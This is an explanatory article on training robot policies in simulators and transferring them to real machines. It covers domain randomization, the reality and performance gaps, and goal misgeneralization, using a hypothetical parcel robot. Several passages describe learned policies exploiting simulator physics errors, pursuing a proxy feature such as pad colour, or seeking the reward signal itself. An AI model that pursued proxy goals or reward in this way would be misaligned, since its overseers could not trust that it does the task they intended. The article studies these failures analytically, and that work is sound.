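# Simulation-to-reality transfer and goals learned from simulated features

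## Training in a simulator and the gap to reality

Simulation-to-reality (sim-to-real) transfer is the practice of training a robot's controller in a simulator and then running it on a physical machine. A simulator is a computer program that computes how an artificial environment responds to the actions of an agent, meaning whatever chooses those actions. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) defines a simulation as an imitation of a system that could exist in the real world. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) report in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that nearly all modern research on robot walking uses sim-to-real transfer.

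Engineers copy the trained neural network's weights from the simulator to the physical machine. These weights encode what the network has learned about how to act, such as how hard to grip and when to shift its balance, along with whatever goals it has learned to pursue. The network learned both in simulation, and neither is guaranteed to carry over to the physical machine.

### Learning from reward

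The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each short time step, the environment is in some *state*, a full description of every object's position and speed and every joint's angle. The agent receives only an *observation*, typically a camera image plus the readings of its own joint sensors, and responds with an *action*, such as a set of motor commands. The environment then enters a new state, and the training process gives the agent a *reward*, a single number that scores what just happened. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that turns observations into actions.

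*A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that one observation may not contain enough information to act on, so an agent often does better if it keeps a running summary of the past. For instance, if the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of a parcel, the policy needs information from earlier images.

Rewards add up over time. The sum is the *return*, and training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

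$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and the expectation averages over random factors such as the starting positions of objects. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 adds about 0.82 to the return at step 20 and about 0.61 at step 50, so training favours the faster of two policies that both complete the task.

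Textbooks describe the search for a policy in terms of goals. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, the agent's goal is to choose the policy that maximizes expected reward. This describes the optimization problem. Whether the trained network itself aims for reward, or for what the reward was meant to measure, is a separate, empirical question.

Part of the reason is that the reward function takes the state as input, while the policy has only observations. Engineers often widen this difference on purpose. *SimToolReal* (2026), a project on robot hands that use tools, gives the exact, instantaneous state to the critic, a second network that estimates future return during training. The policy gets a noisy and delayed version, because that is what it will have on a real robot. At deployment, engineers usually drop the critic and the reward function. The weights no longer change, and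 the policy keeps producing the kinds of actions that earned reward in training, whether or not they are still rewarded.

### Why roboticists train in simulators

Bao and colleagues estimate that a robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable walking gait by trial and error. On hardware, that would mean months of continuous operation, with worn joints, bad falls and a person standing by to reset the machine, whereas falls in a simulator do no damage. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, gives the example of a policy that has to recover when an object starts to slip from its grasp. Such a policy needs to experience many slips, and in simulation an engineer can stage the same slip a thousand times, changing only the friction or only the robot's response, to find out what determines whether the robot recovers.

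Training in simulation is fast mostly because many copies of the robot's environment run at once. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's widely used robot simulator duplicates one prototype scene into thousands of parallel environments on a graphics processor. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies this way in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, then ran them on two models of humanoid robot. They care about training time because engineers repeatedly train a policy, try it on the robot, discover something the simulator got wrong, correct it and train again from the start.

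### A reward made of stored variables

Another advantage of simulators, which matters more for the question of goals, is that the reward takes almost no computation. The simulator already stores the position of every object because it uses those positions to calculate the physics. Isaac Lab keeps them in arrays with one row per robot, so a single calculation can score thousands of scenes at once.

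ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.push_cube* defines such a reward for a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a cube across a table to a target. The program registers a success when the cube's stored position is within 0.1 metres of the target's and the cube's stored height shows that it is still on the table. It then gives a reward of 4. Before that, it gives smaller rewards for bringing the gripper up behind the cube and for moving the cube towards the target's centre.

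The red and white disc that marks the target does not affect the reward. A comment in the code explains that the disc is there only as a visual for videos. In every episode, the program places the target exactly 0.2 metres straight ahead of the cube's starting position. A policy that ignored the disc and pushed each cube 0.2 metres forward would therefore succeed every time, and the reward does not distinguish it from a policy that uses the disc to aim.

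On a real robot, a reward function cannot look up an object's position in stored variables. For tests on a physical arm, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) estimated the position of a cube from a printed marker that two calibrated cameras kept in view. Where markers are impractical, researchers can use a learned model to judge success. *WoVR+* (2026), whose simulator is itself a learned model, uses image classifiers that take three camera views and return "success" or "not yet", trained on recordings in which people marked the moment of success. Such models make mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general vision-language model, used without tuning to judge whether a robot had put a lid on a pot, often credited successes that had not happened, and the policy trained on its judgments was substantially weaker. Simulated rewards may also depend on privileged information, such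 as exact collisions, that no one can obtain on the real machine. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent survey of the subject, counts this as a problem in its own right.

### A robot that delivers parcels

A warehouse robot, for example, might have to carry parcels to a marked pad on the floor, where staff collect them. Its designers build a simulated warehouse and train the policy there. The state includes the parcel's position, which the simulator stores as three numbers, and the pad's outline, stored as the corners of a rectangle. The observation is a camera image and the robot's joint and wheel readings. The actions are commands to the wheels and the arm. The reward is 1 when the parcel's stored position lies inside the pad's stored outline, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step.

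In every training scene the pad is green. The designers may have copied the pad in their own test hall, or they may not have thought about the color. The color is a setting in the part of the simulator that draws the images, so the policy sees it through the camera, but the reward doesn't depend on it. If someone changed the pad to blue halfway through an episode, the simulator would calculate the reward the same way.

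The designers' intended goal is for the robot to put real parcels on the real pad, whatever the colour of the paint. Training includes no real parcels or paint. The policy receives only simulated images, and the reward function only compares stored numbers.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "the gap", which people tend to blame when such a robot does badly in the warehouse. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and real environments. The *performance gap* is the difference between how well a given policy does in the simulator and how well it does in reality.

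The reality gap consists mainly of a gap in dynamics and a gap in perception:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

$T$ gives the probabilities of the next state after an action, $O$ gives the probabilities of what the sensors will report in a state, and $D$ is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. To find the first quantity, one would take situations that arise on the real robot, apply the same actions in the simulator, and average how far the predicted outcomes are from the actual ones. The second is the same average for sensor readings, and neither formula includes a policy's score.

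The performance gap does depend on the policy:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

If the parcel robot delivers 96% of parcels in the simulator and 70% in the warehouse, its performance gap is 0.26, ignoring the discount.

Aljalbout and colleagues treat the performance gap as the one to minimize, because no simulator will ever match the world exactly and a policy that is robust to the differences can still do well. The most common way to make a policy robust is domain randomization, which means training it across many randomly drawn simulator settings. A small performance gap is not enough on its own, since a robot that never leaves its charging dock gets no reward in the simulator or the warehouse and so has a gap of zero. Engineers also want a high return in the simulator, which together with a small gap implies a high return in reality.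 Measuring the return in reality brings back the earlier difficulty, because someone has to judge real deliveries without the variables that defined success in training.

The two gaps can also differ in size. A simulator may get every wall's texture wrong without affecting a policy that ignores walls. But one wrong detail can make a policy that relies on it fail, even if that detail barely changes an average over all the sensor readings.

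As to where the differences come from, Aljalbout and colleagues name four sources.

The first gap is in dynamics. To save computing time, simulators model the contact between two surfaces as a few points with a simplified law of friction, so a grip that holds in the simulator may slip on real cardboard.

The second source of the gap is perception. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) reports that the standard method for simulating a depth camera leaves out the robot's own body, so a downward-pointing camera in the head would produce images without the robot's arms and legs.

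The third is actuation, which covers everything between a command and a movement. Simulators often assume that a motor delivers the requested force instantly. Real motors lag and have limits, and Bao and colleagues warn that a policy trained without the lag tends to become too aggressive or badly timed, and then unstable on the robot.

System design is the fourth source of the gap and the most easily overlooked. Engineers commonly surround a real robot with virtual walls that stop it at a boundary. Simulators rarely include these walls, so the policy encounters interventions it wasn't trained to handle.

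These errors add noise, and policies can also learn to exploit them. Training searches for whatever earns reward, and behaviour that relies on a physics error can be the easiest to find. The Shanghai team describes policies that exploit objects sinking slightly into one another, or spurious kicks caused by rounding in the calculation. It suggests replaying successful behaviour with a finer time step and discarding whatever stops working.

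The same team adds an *objective gap*, which arises when success in the simulator is not success in reality. Their example is a test that credits a part inserted to the right depth even though it would not stay in place in a real fixture. Designers can fix this by rewriting the test. The green pad problem is different because the parcel robot's reward is correct in every training scene, since the robot is rewarded only for parcels on the pad. If the policy has still learned to use the color green to decide where to go, designers who audit the reward will find no mistake in it.

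The performance gap also isn't enough to tell why a policy failed. For example, two robots might be meant to deliver parcels to a blue pad in a warehouse with a green doormat by the exit. One heads for the pad but drops its parcels on the way because the simulator modeled friction incorrectly. The other carries every parcel smoothly to the doormat, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization. Both score zero, so if they scored the same in the simulator, they have the same performance gap. Better simulated physics would help the first robot but not the second. Anyone who moves a policy out of its simulator therefore has to check whether both its skills and its goal carry over.

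## How skills are carried from simulator to robot

Roboticists have worked for about thirty years on transferring skills from simulators to robots. Their main difficulty is that a policy can come to depend on any regularity in its simulator, including regularities that exist only because a programmer had to choose some value. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, described this problem and proposed a remedy close to what engineers now call domain randomization.

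### Jakobi's unreliable simulations

Nick Jakobi, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to produce robot controllers. A program scored many small neural networks on a simulated task, bred new ones from those that did well, and repeated this over many generations.

Jakobi observed that a simulator only has to be accurate about the things a controller relies on. In his method, the designer picks a "base set" of interactions that suffice for the task, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals, and models those. Everything else in the simulator has no basis in reality, so the designer varies it at random from one trial to the next, widely enough that no controller using it could score reliably. The designer also varies the base set slightly, so that successful controllers can tolerate modelling errors.

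The changes have to come between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and two colleagues had added more noise to a simulator than the real robot encounters, and the extra noise was present in every trial. Evolution produced controllers that used the noise, and they scored well in simulation but failed badly on the robot.

Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. The robot drove up the stem of a T-shaped maze, passed a light shining from one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. Its infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so nearly everywhere in the maze they give the same readings as in an endless straight corridor. Jakobi therefore simulated the corridor instead of the maze. At the junction, where the maze differs from a corridor, he randomized the interaction between sensors and walls. The whole simulator took about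 300 lines of code and two small look-up tables. In a second experiment, a robot hanging from a gantry had to tell a triangle from a square by sight and steer towards the triangle. In both experiments, the controllers that scored reliably in simulation also worked robustly on the physical robot.

If the simulator varies too much, no reliable controller evolves. The recipe also requires the designer to spot the filler, which Jakobi considered the hardest part. In the parcel robot's simulator, the green of the pad is filler if the real pad might be another colour, but designers who never thought about the colour would not vary it.

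### Domain randomization

The idea returned with deep learning. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) credits Tobin and colleagues (2017) with popularizing randomization for perception and Peng and colleagues (2018) with popularizing it for dynamics. In a follow-up, Tobin's group trained a network to choose grasps using only unrealistic, computer-generated shapes. In simulation, it succeeded on 92% of realistic objects it had not seen before, and with a real robot it succeeded on 80% of grasps, according to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026). In other early work, Sadeghi and Levine flew a real quadrotor indoors with a network trained only on synthetic images. They did not try hard to make the images realistic. Instead, they varied the lighting and surfaces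 so heavily that only the geometry of the rooms remained a dependable guide to open space.

In its modern form, the method is an optimization problem. Let $\xi$ be a list of simulator settings, such as masses, friction coefficients and lamp positions, and let $\nu$ be the distribution from which the training program draws them. Each draw gives one *level*, a particular setting of the simulator. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return:

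$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_{\xi}(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\xi$. The program draws a level at the start of each episode, runs the policy there, updates the weights and draws again. For the parcel robot, one episode might have a 1-kilogram parcel on a dry floor and the next an 8-kilogram parcel on a slippery one. The roboticist Eric Jang (2021) describes the hope behind this, which is that the real world will be just one more instance of the training distribution.

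The policy does not receive $\xi$, so the best policy usually needs memory. When a robot nudges a parcel, the distance the parcel slides is evidence of its weight, and a network that retains this evidence can adjust how hard the robot pushes for the rest of the episode.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, measured how much randomization mattered for vision. Their network at OpenAI estimated the orientation of a Rubik's cube from camera images. Without randomization, its average error was about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, no better than random guessing. With randomization, the error rose to 6.5 degrees on simulated images but fell to 7.8 degrees on real ones.

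Jang also describes a different approach, building an adapter that makes simulated sensor readings look like real ones. Díez and Aznar warn that, with this approach, an image generator that optimizes only for realism can alter or remove the obstacle the robot is supposed to avoid.

### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, asked how bad the policy $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ can be on the real robot. They measured

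$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi^{*}) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the best possible policy for the real environment. This is not the performance gap, which compares a policy's scores in two places. It is the policy's *regret* in the real environment, meaning how far it falls short of the best return achievable there.

The setting is idealized. The simulator has $M$ levels, one of which exactly matches the real environment, but nobody knows which one. Training finds the optimum of the averaged objective, and the policy has memory. An episode lasts $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so the gap is at most $H$. The robot can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average, which rules out irrecoverable mistakes.

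The core of the proof assumes that some policy has regret of at most $C$ on every level. The randomized policy has the highest average return of all policies, so its average regret is also at most $C$, and its total regret over the $M$ levels is at most $MC$. Regret is never negative, so the gap, which is the regret on the one real level, is also at most $MC$.

It remains to find a policy with a small $C$. When the levels differ clearly from one another, Chen and colleagues construct one that first tries the most informative actions, works out which level it is on, and then acts optimally. The resulting gap grows only with powers of the logarithm of $H$. When the levels may be too similar to tell apart, they obtain

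$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) = O\left(D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}\right)$$

Ignoring the logarithm, making an episode four times as long roughly doubles this bound on the total loss, which halves the bound on the loss per step. Growth with $\sqrt{H}$ is provably unavoidable in the worst case, whatever the policy.

The bound also grows with $M$, so the guarantee weakens as designers add levels that are not the real one. With infinitely many levels, Chen and colleagues divide by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real environment. There is therefore no guarantee if the range misses the real environment, and only a poor one if the range is much too wide. If similar levels don't lead to similar returns, the gap can be of order $H$, the worst possible.

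Every level, including the one that represents the real environment, also shares one reward function, and the theorems concern a policy that maximizes this reward perfectly. They therefore bound how much skill a robot loses in transfer, assuming it is pursuing the right goal.

### Measuring the robot first

Engineers can also make the simulator more accurate. In *system identification*, they send the real robot a series of commands, record how it moves, and search for the simulator settings that best reproduce the recording. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to their real and simulated robot hands and found that the joints moved differently. In a real finger, the segment nearer the palm bends before the outer one, but the simulated segments moved about equally. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger and fitted the settings to the recordings, which significantly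 improved performance.

Careful measurement is sometimes enough for a policy to transfer to a real robot. Díez and Aznar report that Azzam and colleagues modelled a drone's dynamics closely, trained a collision-avoidance policy without randomization, and achieved a 90% success rate in real flights. They also describe an opposite approach by Truong and colleagues, who trained a navigation policy in a fast, crude simulator. The policy only chose a desired velocity, which the robot's own low-level controller then had to achieve. Because the simulator left out the detailed physics, the policy could not exploit errors in how that physics was modelled.

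Measurement and randomization can be combined by fitting the distribution itself to real data. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that starts from a fixed set $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded real steps, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. It chooses the distribution $p$ over settings under which the recordings are most probable:

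$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal{D}}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[P_{\xi}(s'\mid s,a)\right]$$

Here $P_{\xi}(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that a simulator with settings $\xi$ assigns to what the robot did. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the recordings accumulate, the fitted distribution narrows to a single point at the true settings. The method therefore shifts from randomization to ordinary system identification as it gets more data. The proof requires that some setting of the simulator matches the real robot exactly and that no other mixture of settings produces the same behaviour.

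### The pendulum study

Time on the real robot is scarce, so engineers must decide how much of it to spend on measurement and how much uncertainty to handle with randomization. Rizvi and Tomar tested this trade-off on a small problem, swinging up and balancing a pendulum. A second simulator stood in for the real robot, with a hidden mass of 2.0 and rod length of 1.5. An engineer without measurements would assume 1.0 for both.

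They varied the number of real rollouts (recorded runs on the hidden pendulum) used to estimate its mass and length, and the width of the range around that estimate from which training drew its levels. They trained a policy ten times for each combination, 250 training runs in all, and scored the policies on the hidden pendulum without further tuning. The score is the negative of a summed cost, so higher is better.

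With no real data and no randomization, the average return was about -771. Five real rollouts raised it to about -420, and ten raised it to -344. Further rollouts barely changed it, and the best result in the study was -337, with fifty rollouts. With any real data, randomizing around the estimate only lowered the return, and the widest range lowered it by 165 to 198 points.

These ranges were centred on the estimate, so without real data even the widest one did not include the true mass. Rizvi and Tomar therefore ran another test, also without real data, drawing mass and length from between 0.3 and 3.0, which easily includes the true values. The return was -749, statistically indistinguishable from the return without randomization. They explain that a single policy trained to handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one. They also say that the wide range may have needed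 longer training. Chen and colleagues' theory suggests another reason, since its guarantees depend on a policy with memory, and Rizvi and Tomar describe a standard learning algorithm without mentioning memory.

After ten rollouts, a rough estimate of the pendulum's properties was enough to produce a much better policy. Even after fifty, the estimates were still wrong by 0.64 on average, compared with 1.12 before any measurement.

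Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that their training simulator could represent the true system exactly. The two simulators used the same equations and differed only in mass and length, so measuring those values was almost bound to work. On real hardware, much of the error comes from things missing from the equations, such as backlash in the gears or delays in the motors, and no choice of mass and length can account for them. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be useful for this kind of error. They cite other work in which injecting random forces did about as well as more elaborate adaptation when the simulator could not represent the real system. In their own study, randomizing without data helped when they moved the hidden pendulum's parameters further from the engineer's assumed values. The result supports, as a rule of thumb, measuring whatever the simulator can represent and randomizing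 over the rest.

### Adapting on the robot and mixing in real data

Engineers can continue training a policy on the hardware after it leaves the simulator. Rizvi and Tomar cite a study in which 20 to 50 real episodes substantially improved a pendulum policy that had learned with randomization. A method called SimOpt instead uses real runs to update the simulator's randomization distribution, then resumes training in the corrected simulator.

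A policy with memory can also adapt while its weights stay fixed. Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs of this in their robot hand, whose network carries an internal state over time. They attribute the adaptation to the variety of the training levels. No single way of moving the fingers works on all of them, so the network does better if it uses the first few seconds of contact to infer how the current hand and cube behave.

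Díez and Aznar trained on 45,225 simulated images of indoor corridors and 4,556 real ones. One network compressed the simulated images into short codes, another compressed the real images, and a third reconstructed images from both kinds of code. Sharing the third network pushes both sets of codes into one format, so a navigation policy can work with either. The policy classified real images correctly about 91% of the time, significantly better than training on either source alone, and it guided a cheap robot along a real corridor.

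Training on real data doesn't always work better than training in simulation. In *Deep Drone Racing* (2019), a policy trained on many simulated images handled changes in lighting and visual distractions better than one trained only on real images, which were accurate but fewer in number.

### The record on physical robots

OpenAI's robot hand is the best-known test of these methods. Akkaya and colleagues trained both its control policy and its vision network entirely in simulation. They used real measurements to calibrate the simulated hand but did not try to calibrate the dynamics of the Rubik's Cube it handled. Instead, they used *automatic domain randomization*, which starts with a single simulated environment and widens the ranges of its randomized parameters as the policy improves.

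The team first tested automatic randomization on an easier task, turning a plain block to as many as 50 requested orientations in a row. A policy trained with hand-picked randomization ranges averaged 42.5 in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The best policy trained with automatic randomization averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand. The simulated scores were nearly equal despite the twelvefold difference on hardware. Hand-picked ranges had worked better for the team before, but the team hadn't retuned them after changing the robot.

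On the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed sequences needing 15 face rotations in 60% of trials and the hardest sequences, which need 26, in 20%. Each figure comes from only ten trials. In these trials, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the rates fell to 20% and zero. Standard software, not the policy, worked out how to solve the puzzle, and the hand carried out the moves.

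Transfer from simulation succeeds most routinely with walking robots. The humanoids of Seo and colleagues are one example, and Aljalbout and colleagues point to four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain after training in simulation. Success is harder to count for walking than for solving a cube, because walking has no natural end point.

In June 2022, researchers in Zurich raced a drone-racing policy against three human champions in time trials, after giving each pilot a week to practise on the track. The policy had trained in simulation for ten minutes on an ordinary workstation, and it beat all three, according to *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023). It had considerable advantages, since a motion-capture system gave it nearly perfect information about its position and it reacted with less delay than the humans. Swift, another 2022 system, used sensors on the drone itself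 and beat champion-level pilots head to head. But its developers had used motion-capture recordings to train a correction for errors in its observations, so not all of its training was simulated.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result so far. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organizers allowed one forward-facing camera, onboard motion sensors and no external tracking. The team from Delft University of Technology won the time trial, completing two laps in 16.56 seconds at speeds up to 100 kilometres an hour, and then knocked out three human world champions in a row. The results sheet lists no finishing times for the human pilots in these three races, or for the drone in the final, so the margins are less informative than the lap times. The fastest human time on the sheet is 19.14 seconds.

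The controller learned entirely in simulation, with every physical parameter of the drone randomized. It is a network with three layers of 64 units that sends commands straight to the motors. The team still used real flights to measure the camera's angle, which shifted after every crash or repair because the mount was flexible. They would fly a cautious network around the track, compare where the gates appeared in the images with where they should have been, and correct the angle.

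Their most cautious network completed 88.4% of 43 real flights, and the team attributed most of the failures to development or hardware problems. In simulation, all their networks finished about 90% of the time. Simulated lap times matched real ones closely, but crash rates matched less well because the simulator left out the vision system's errors. The networks also show a trade-off like the pendulum's. The most reliable network was trained with most parameters varied by 50%, while the fastest was trained with several of them varied by only 15 or 20%. The team also changed the reward between networks, so randomization alone may not explain the difference in speed.

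### Levine's case for real data

The drone and the hand did all their practice in simulation and used measurements from the real world. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, doubts that this approach will take robots much further. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he argued that experience an AI system generates for itself cannot teach it anything new about the world. The system can rehearse and compare alternatives, but information about how the world behaves has to come from outside the system. Traditionally, people supplied that information by writing down the equations. Levine thinks the best simulators will increasingly be learned models, which get their knowledge from real data.

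In his essay "Sporks of AGI", Levine applies a related argument to all substitutes for real robot data, including simulation and videos of people. What a model learns from such data carries over to the robot to the extent that the model processes it like real robot data. More capable models are better at distinguishing the two, so the substitutes become less useful as models improve. Preventing a model from distinguishing them removes information it could use. He concludes that substitutes can supplement real data but not replace it.

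Several readers of the essay objected. One called it nearly a tautology that the best thing to train on is the thing itself, and said the useful question is how much real-world training a robot needs. A tennis player can learn most of the game from drills and then move on to real opponents. Another suggested that simulators may improve faster than models' ability to detect them, and a third doubted that physical robots could produce enough trial and error in weeks or months. World Labs, which had just taken in a robot-simulation firm, makes a commercial case for simulation in *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026). It argues that every new task or site can require substantial manual work on hardware, where failures are slow to find and costly to recover from. It proposes building simulations from real scenes, which would put real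 information into the simulator and so partly meet Levine's demand.

These results support Levine's point about information more than they support general pessimism about simulation. Someone had to measure the hand's joints and the drone's camera angle, and in the pendulum study no amount of randomization could replace ten real rollouts. But little real information was needed, because engineers already have good equations for a flying drone. Their equations for a shirt being folded by a robot are much worse. Levine expects simulation to become more useful once a model has learned enough from real data, just as language models benefit from synthetic text after learning from human writing.

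### What the record shows about goals

On the podcast, Levine also compared robots with airline pilots. A pilot in a flight simulator wants to fly a real aeroplane, and knows that passengers will eventually depend on the pilot's skill. A model in training has no such purpose outside the simulator, which is just one more thing to master. Despite this difference, the record is not full of robots that mastered the wrong thing. This is weak evidence that simulated training produces the right goals, because of how engineers set up and test these robots.

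The target usually comes from outside the policy. A person steers a walking robot by commanding a speed and a direction, software told OpenAI's robot hand which face of a Rubik's Cube to turn, and robots built on language models receive the target as a sentence. If the target keeps changing during training, a policy that ignores it will score badly. In OpenAI's earlier block task, for example, the requested orientation changed after every success. When the hand accidentally turned the wrong face of the cube, its best policies usually turned it back and continued with the original instruction. This suggests that the policy was following the instruction rather than repeating a memorized series of finger movements.

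People also judge the result in the real world. In 1997, Jakobi counted a transfer as successful only if the robot reliably did the task in reality, whatever its simulated score. Race organizers time the drone, and sensors in the cube detect whether the face has turned. So if a policy had learned a goal that made it behave differently in these tests, someone would have noticed.

But the tests rarely create a situation in which a wrong goal would lead to different behaviour. Suppose a drone trains and races on the same course. It may have learned to fly through gates or to follow that particular route, and it would win either way. Moving a gate would show which it had learned, but racing teams have no reason to do this if the gates will stay where they are.

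Errors in a simulator's physics are much easier to catch than a goal learned from the wrong feature. If the simulated parcel robot learns to wedge a parcel against a shelf so that a rounding error kicks it onto the pad, the trick will fail in the warehouse, where the rounding error doesn't exist, and the engineers will find out on the first day. Randomizing the physics may even remove the trick during training by making the kick unreliable. But if the real pad is green, a policy that has learned to head for green will make every delivery correctly until someone repaints the pad, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

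## What a goal learned in a simulator can be about

The parcel robot's policy is a function from past observations to actions. Nobody wrote a target into its weights, so the claim that the robot "wants" to put parcels on the pad is an explanation of its behaviour. The robot may be pursuing something else, or it may have nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

### When a policy has a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people may describe a system in terms of beliefs and desires when that description helps them predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They take a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a system observed and did, and work out how probable it is under two kinds of explanation. On the *agent* explanation, the system chooses actions that serve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. On the *device*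 explanation, it follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right when there is a wall in front". Nobody knows beforehand which goal or rule to try, so the calculation averages over many of each. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the two averages, in slightly different notation, as

$$A(\tau)=\sum_{R}w_{R}\,P(\tau\mid R)\qquad B(\tau)=\sum_{d}w_{d}\,P(\tau\mid d)$$

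$A$ is the average for agents and $B$ the average for devices. $R$ ranges over goals, written as reward functions, and $d$ over devices. Each $w$ is a prior weight, which expresses how plausible that goal or device seemed before anyone watched the system. An observer who starts with even odds then gives the agent explanation a probability of

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{A(\tau)}{A(\tau)+B(\tau)}$$

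Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device explanations for the movements of a triangle on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanation assumed that the triangle's goal was one of the balloons. The device explanation assumed that each move came from a table with 24 entries, one for every combination of the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by more than 900 to one. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they favoured the device explanation by nearly 300 million to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach.

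It is an over-attribution to say that a system has a goal when describing it as a device explains its behaviour at least as well. A rule about turning right explains everything a wall-following triangle does, though people may be tempted to say that it wants to avoid walls. The calculation did not test that description because it can only compare the goals people include, and wall avoidance was not among them. People could make the same mistake about a policy that blindly pushes every cube the same distance in ManiSkill's task, because it looks as if it is aiming.

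A network can react to its inputs without planning and still count as an agent. AlphaGo's policy network plays the board game Go well without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but the description "it wants to win at Go" predicts most of what it does.

Langosco and colleagues use the comparison to define goal misgeneralization. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment and $A$ exceeds $B$, on average, for its trajectories there. They checked the definition on a grid where the target had stayed in one place during training. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that kept navigating to the old location was an agent, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one path and did poorly off it. They concede that the method is hard to use on larger problems, because it requires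 a sensible prior over goals and the sums quickly become intractable.

Later measures do not use a list of devices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions based on a goal with chance. A mouse that always goes towards its cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes measuring goal-directedness as the ratio of a policy's likelihood under a more goal-directed way of generating policies to its likelihood under a less goal-directed one.

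Any score for how well a goal predicts a policy's behaviour depends on the variables the researcher picks. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the trivial goal of producing exactly the actions it produces. They also warn that a spurious goal can predict behaviour well in one setting because it is correlated with the true goal there, and suggest that interventions might distinguish the two.

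### Five candidate anchors for the parcel robot

Suppose the parcel robot passes the test and counts as an agent. Its *anchor* is the feature that its goal-directed behaviour tracks. When the robot delivers a parcel successfully in training, at least five things happen together: the training program issues a reward of 1, the camera shows a parcel on a pad, the simulator's stored position for the parcel falls inside the pad's outline, there is green under a box, and the parcel rests on the pad. Any of these could be the anchor, and an experimenter can find out which only by arranging for one to occur without the others.

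**The reward signal.** Engineers could build a test level in which a delivery gives a reward of 0 and standing beside an empty shelf gives a reward of 1. The policy does not observe its reward, so they would also have to show it, perhaps on a display on the simulated wall that had shown the current reward throughout training. A robot whose goal is reward would abandon its parcel and stand by the shelf. In a real warehouse, no program computes a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models that aim to please the program grading them, since the approval they seek is undefined when no grader is present. The robot might keep delivering because delivery always went with reward in training, or it might search the walls for a display, and its goal does not determine which.

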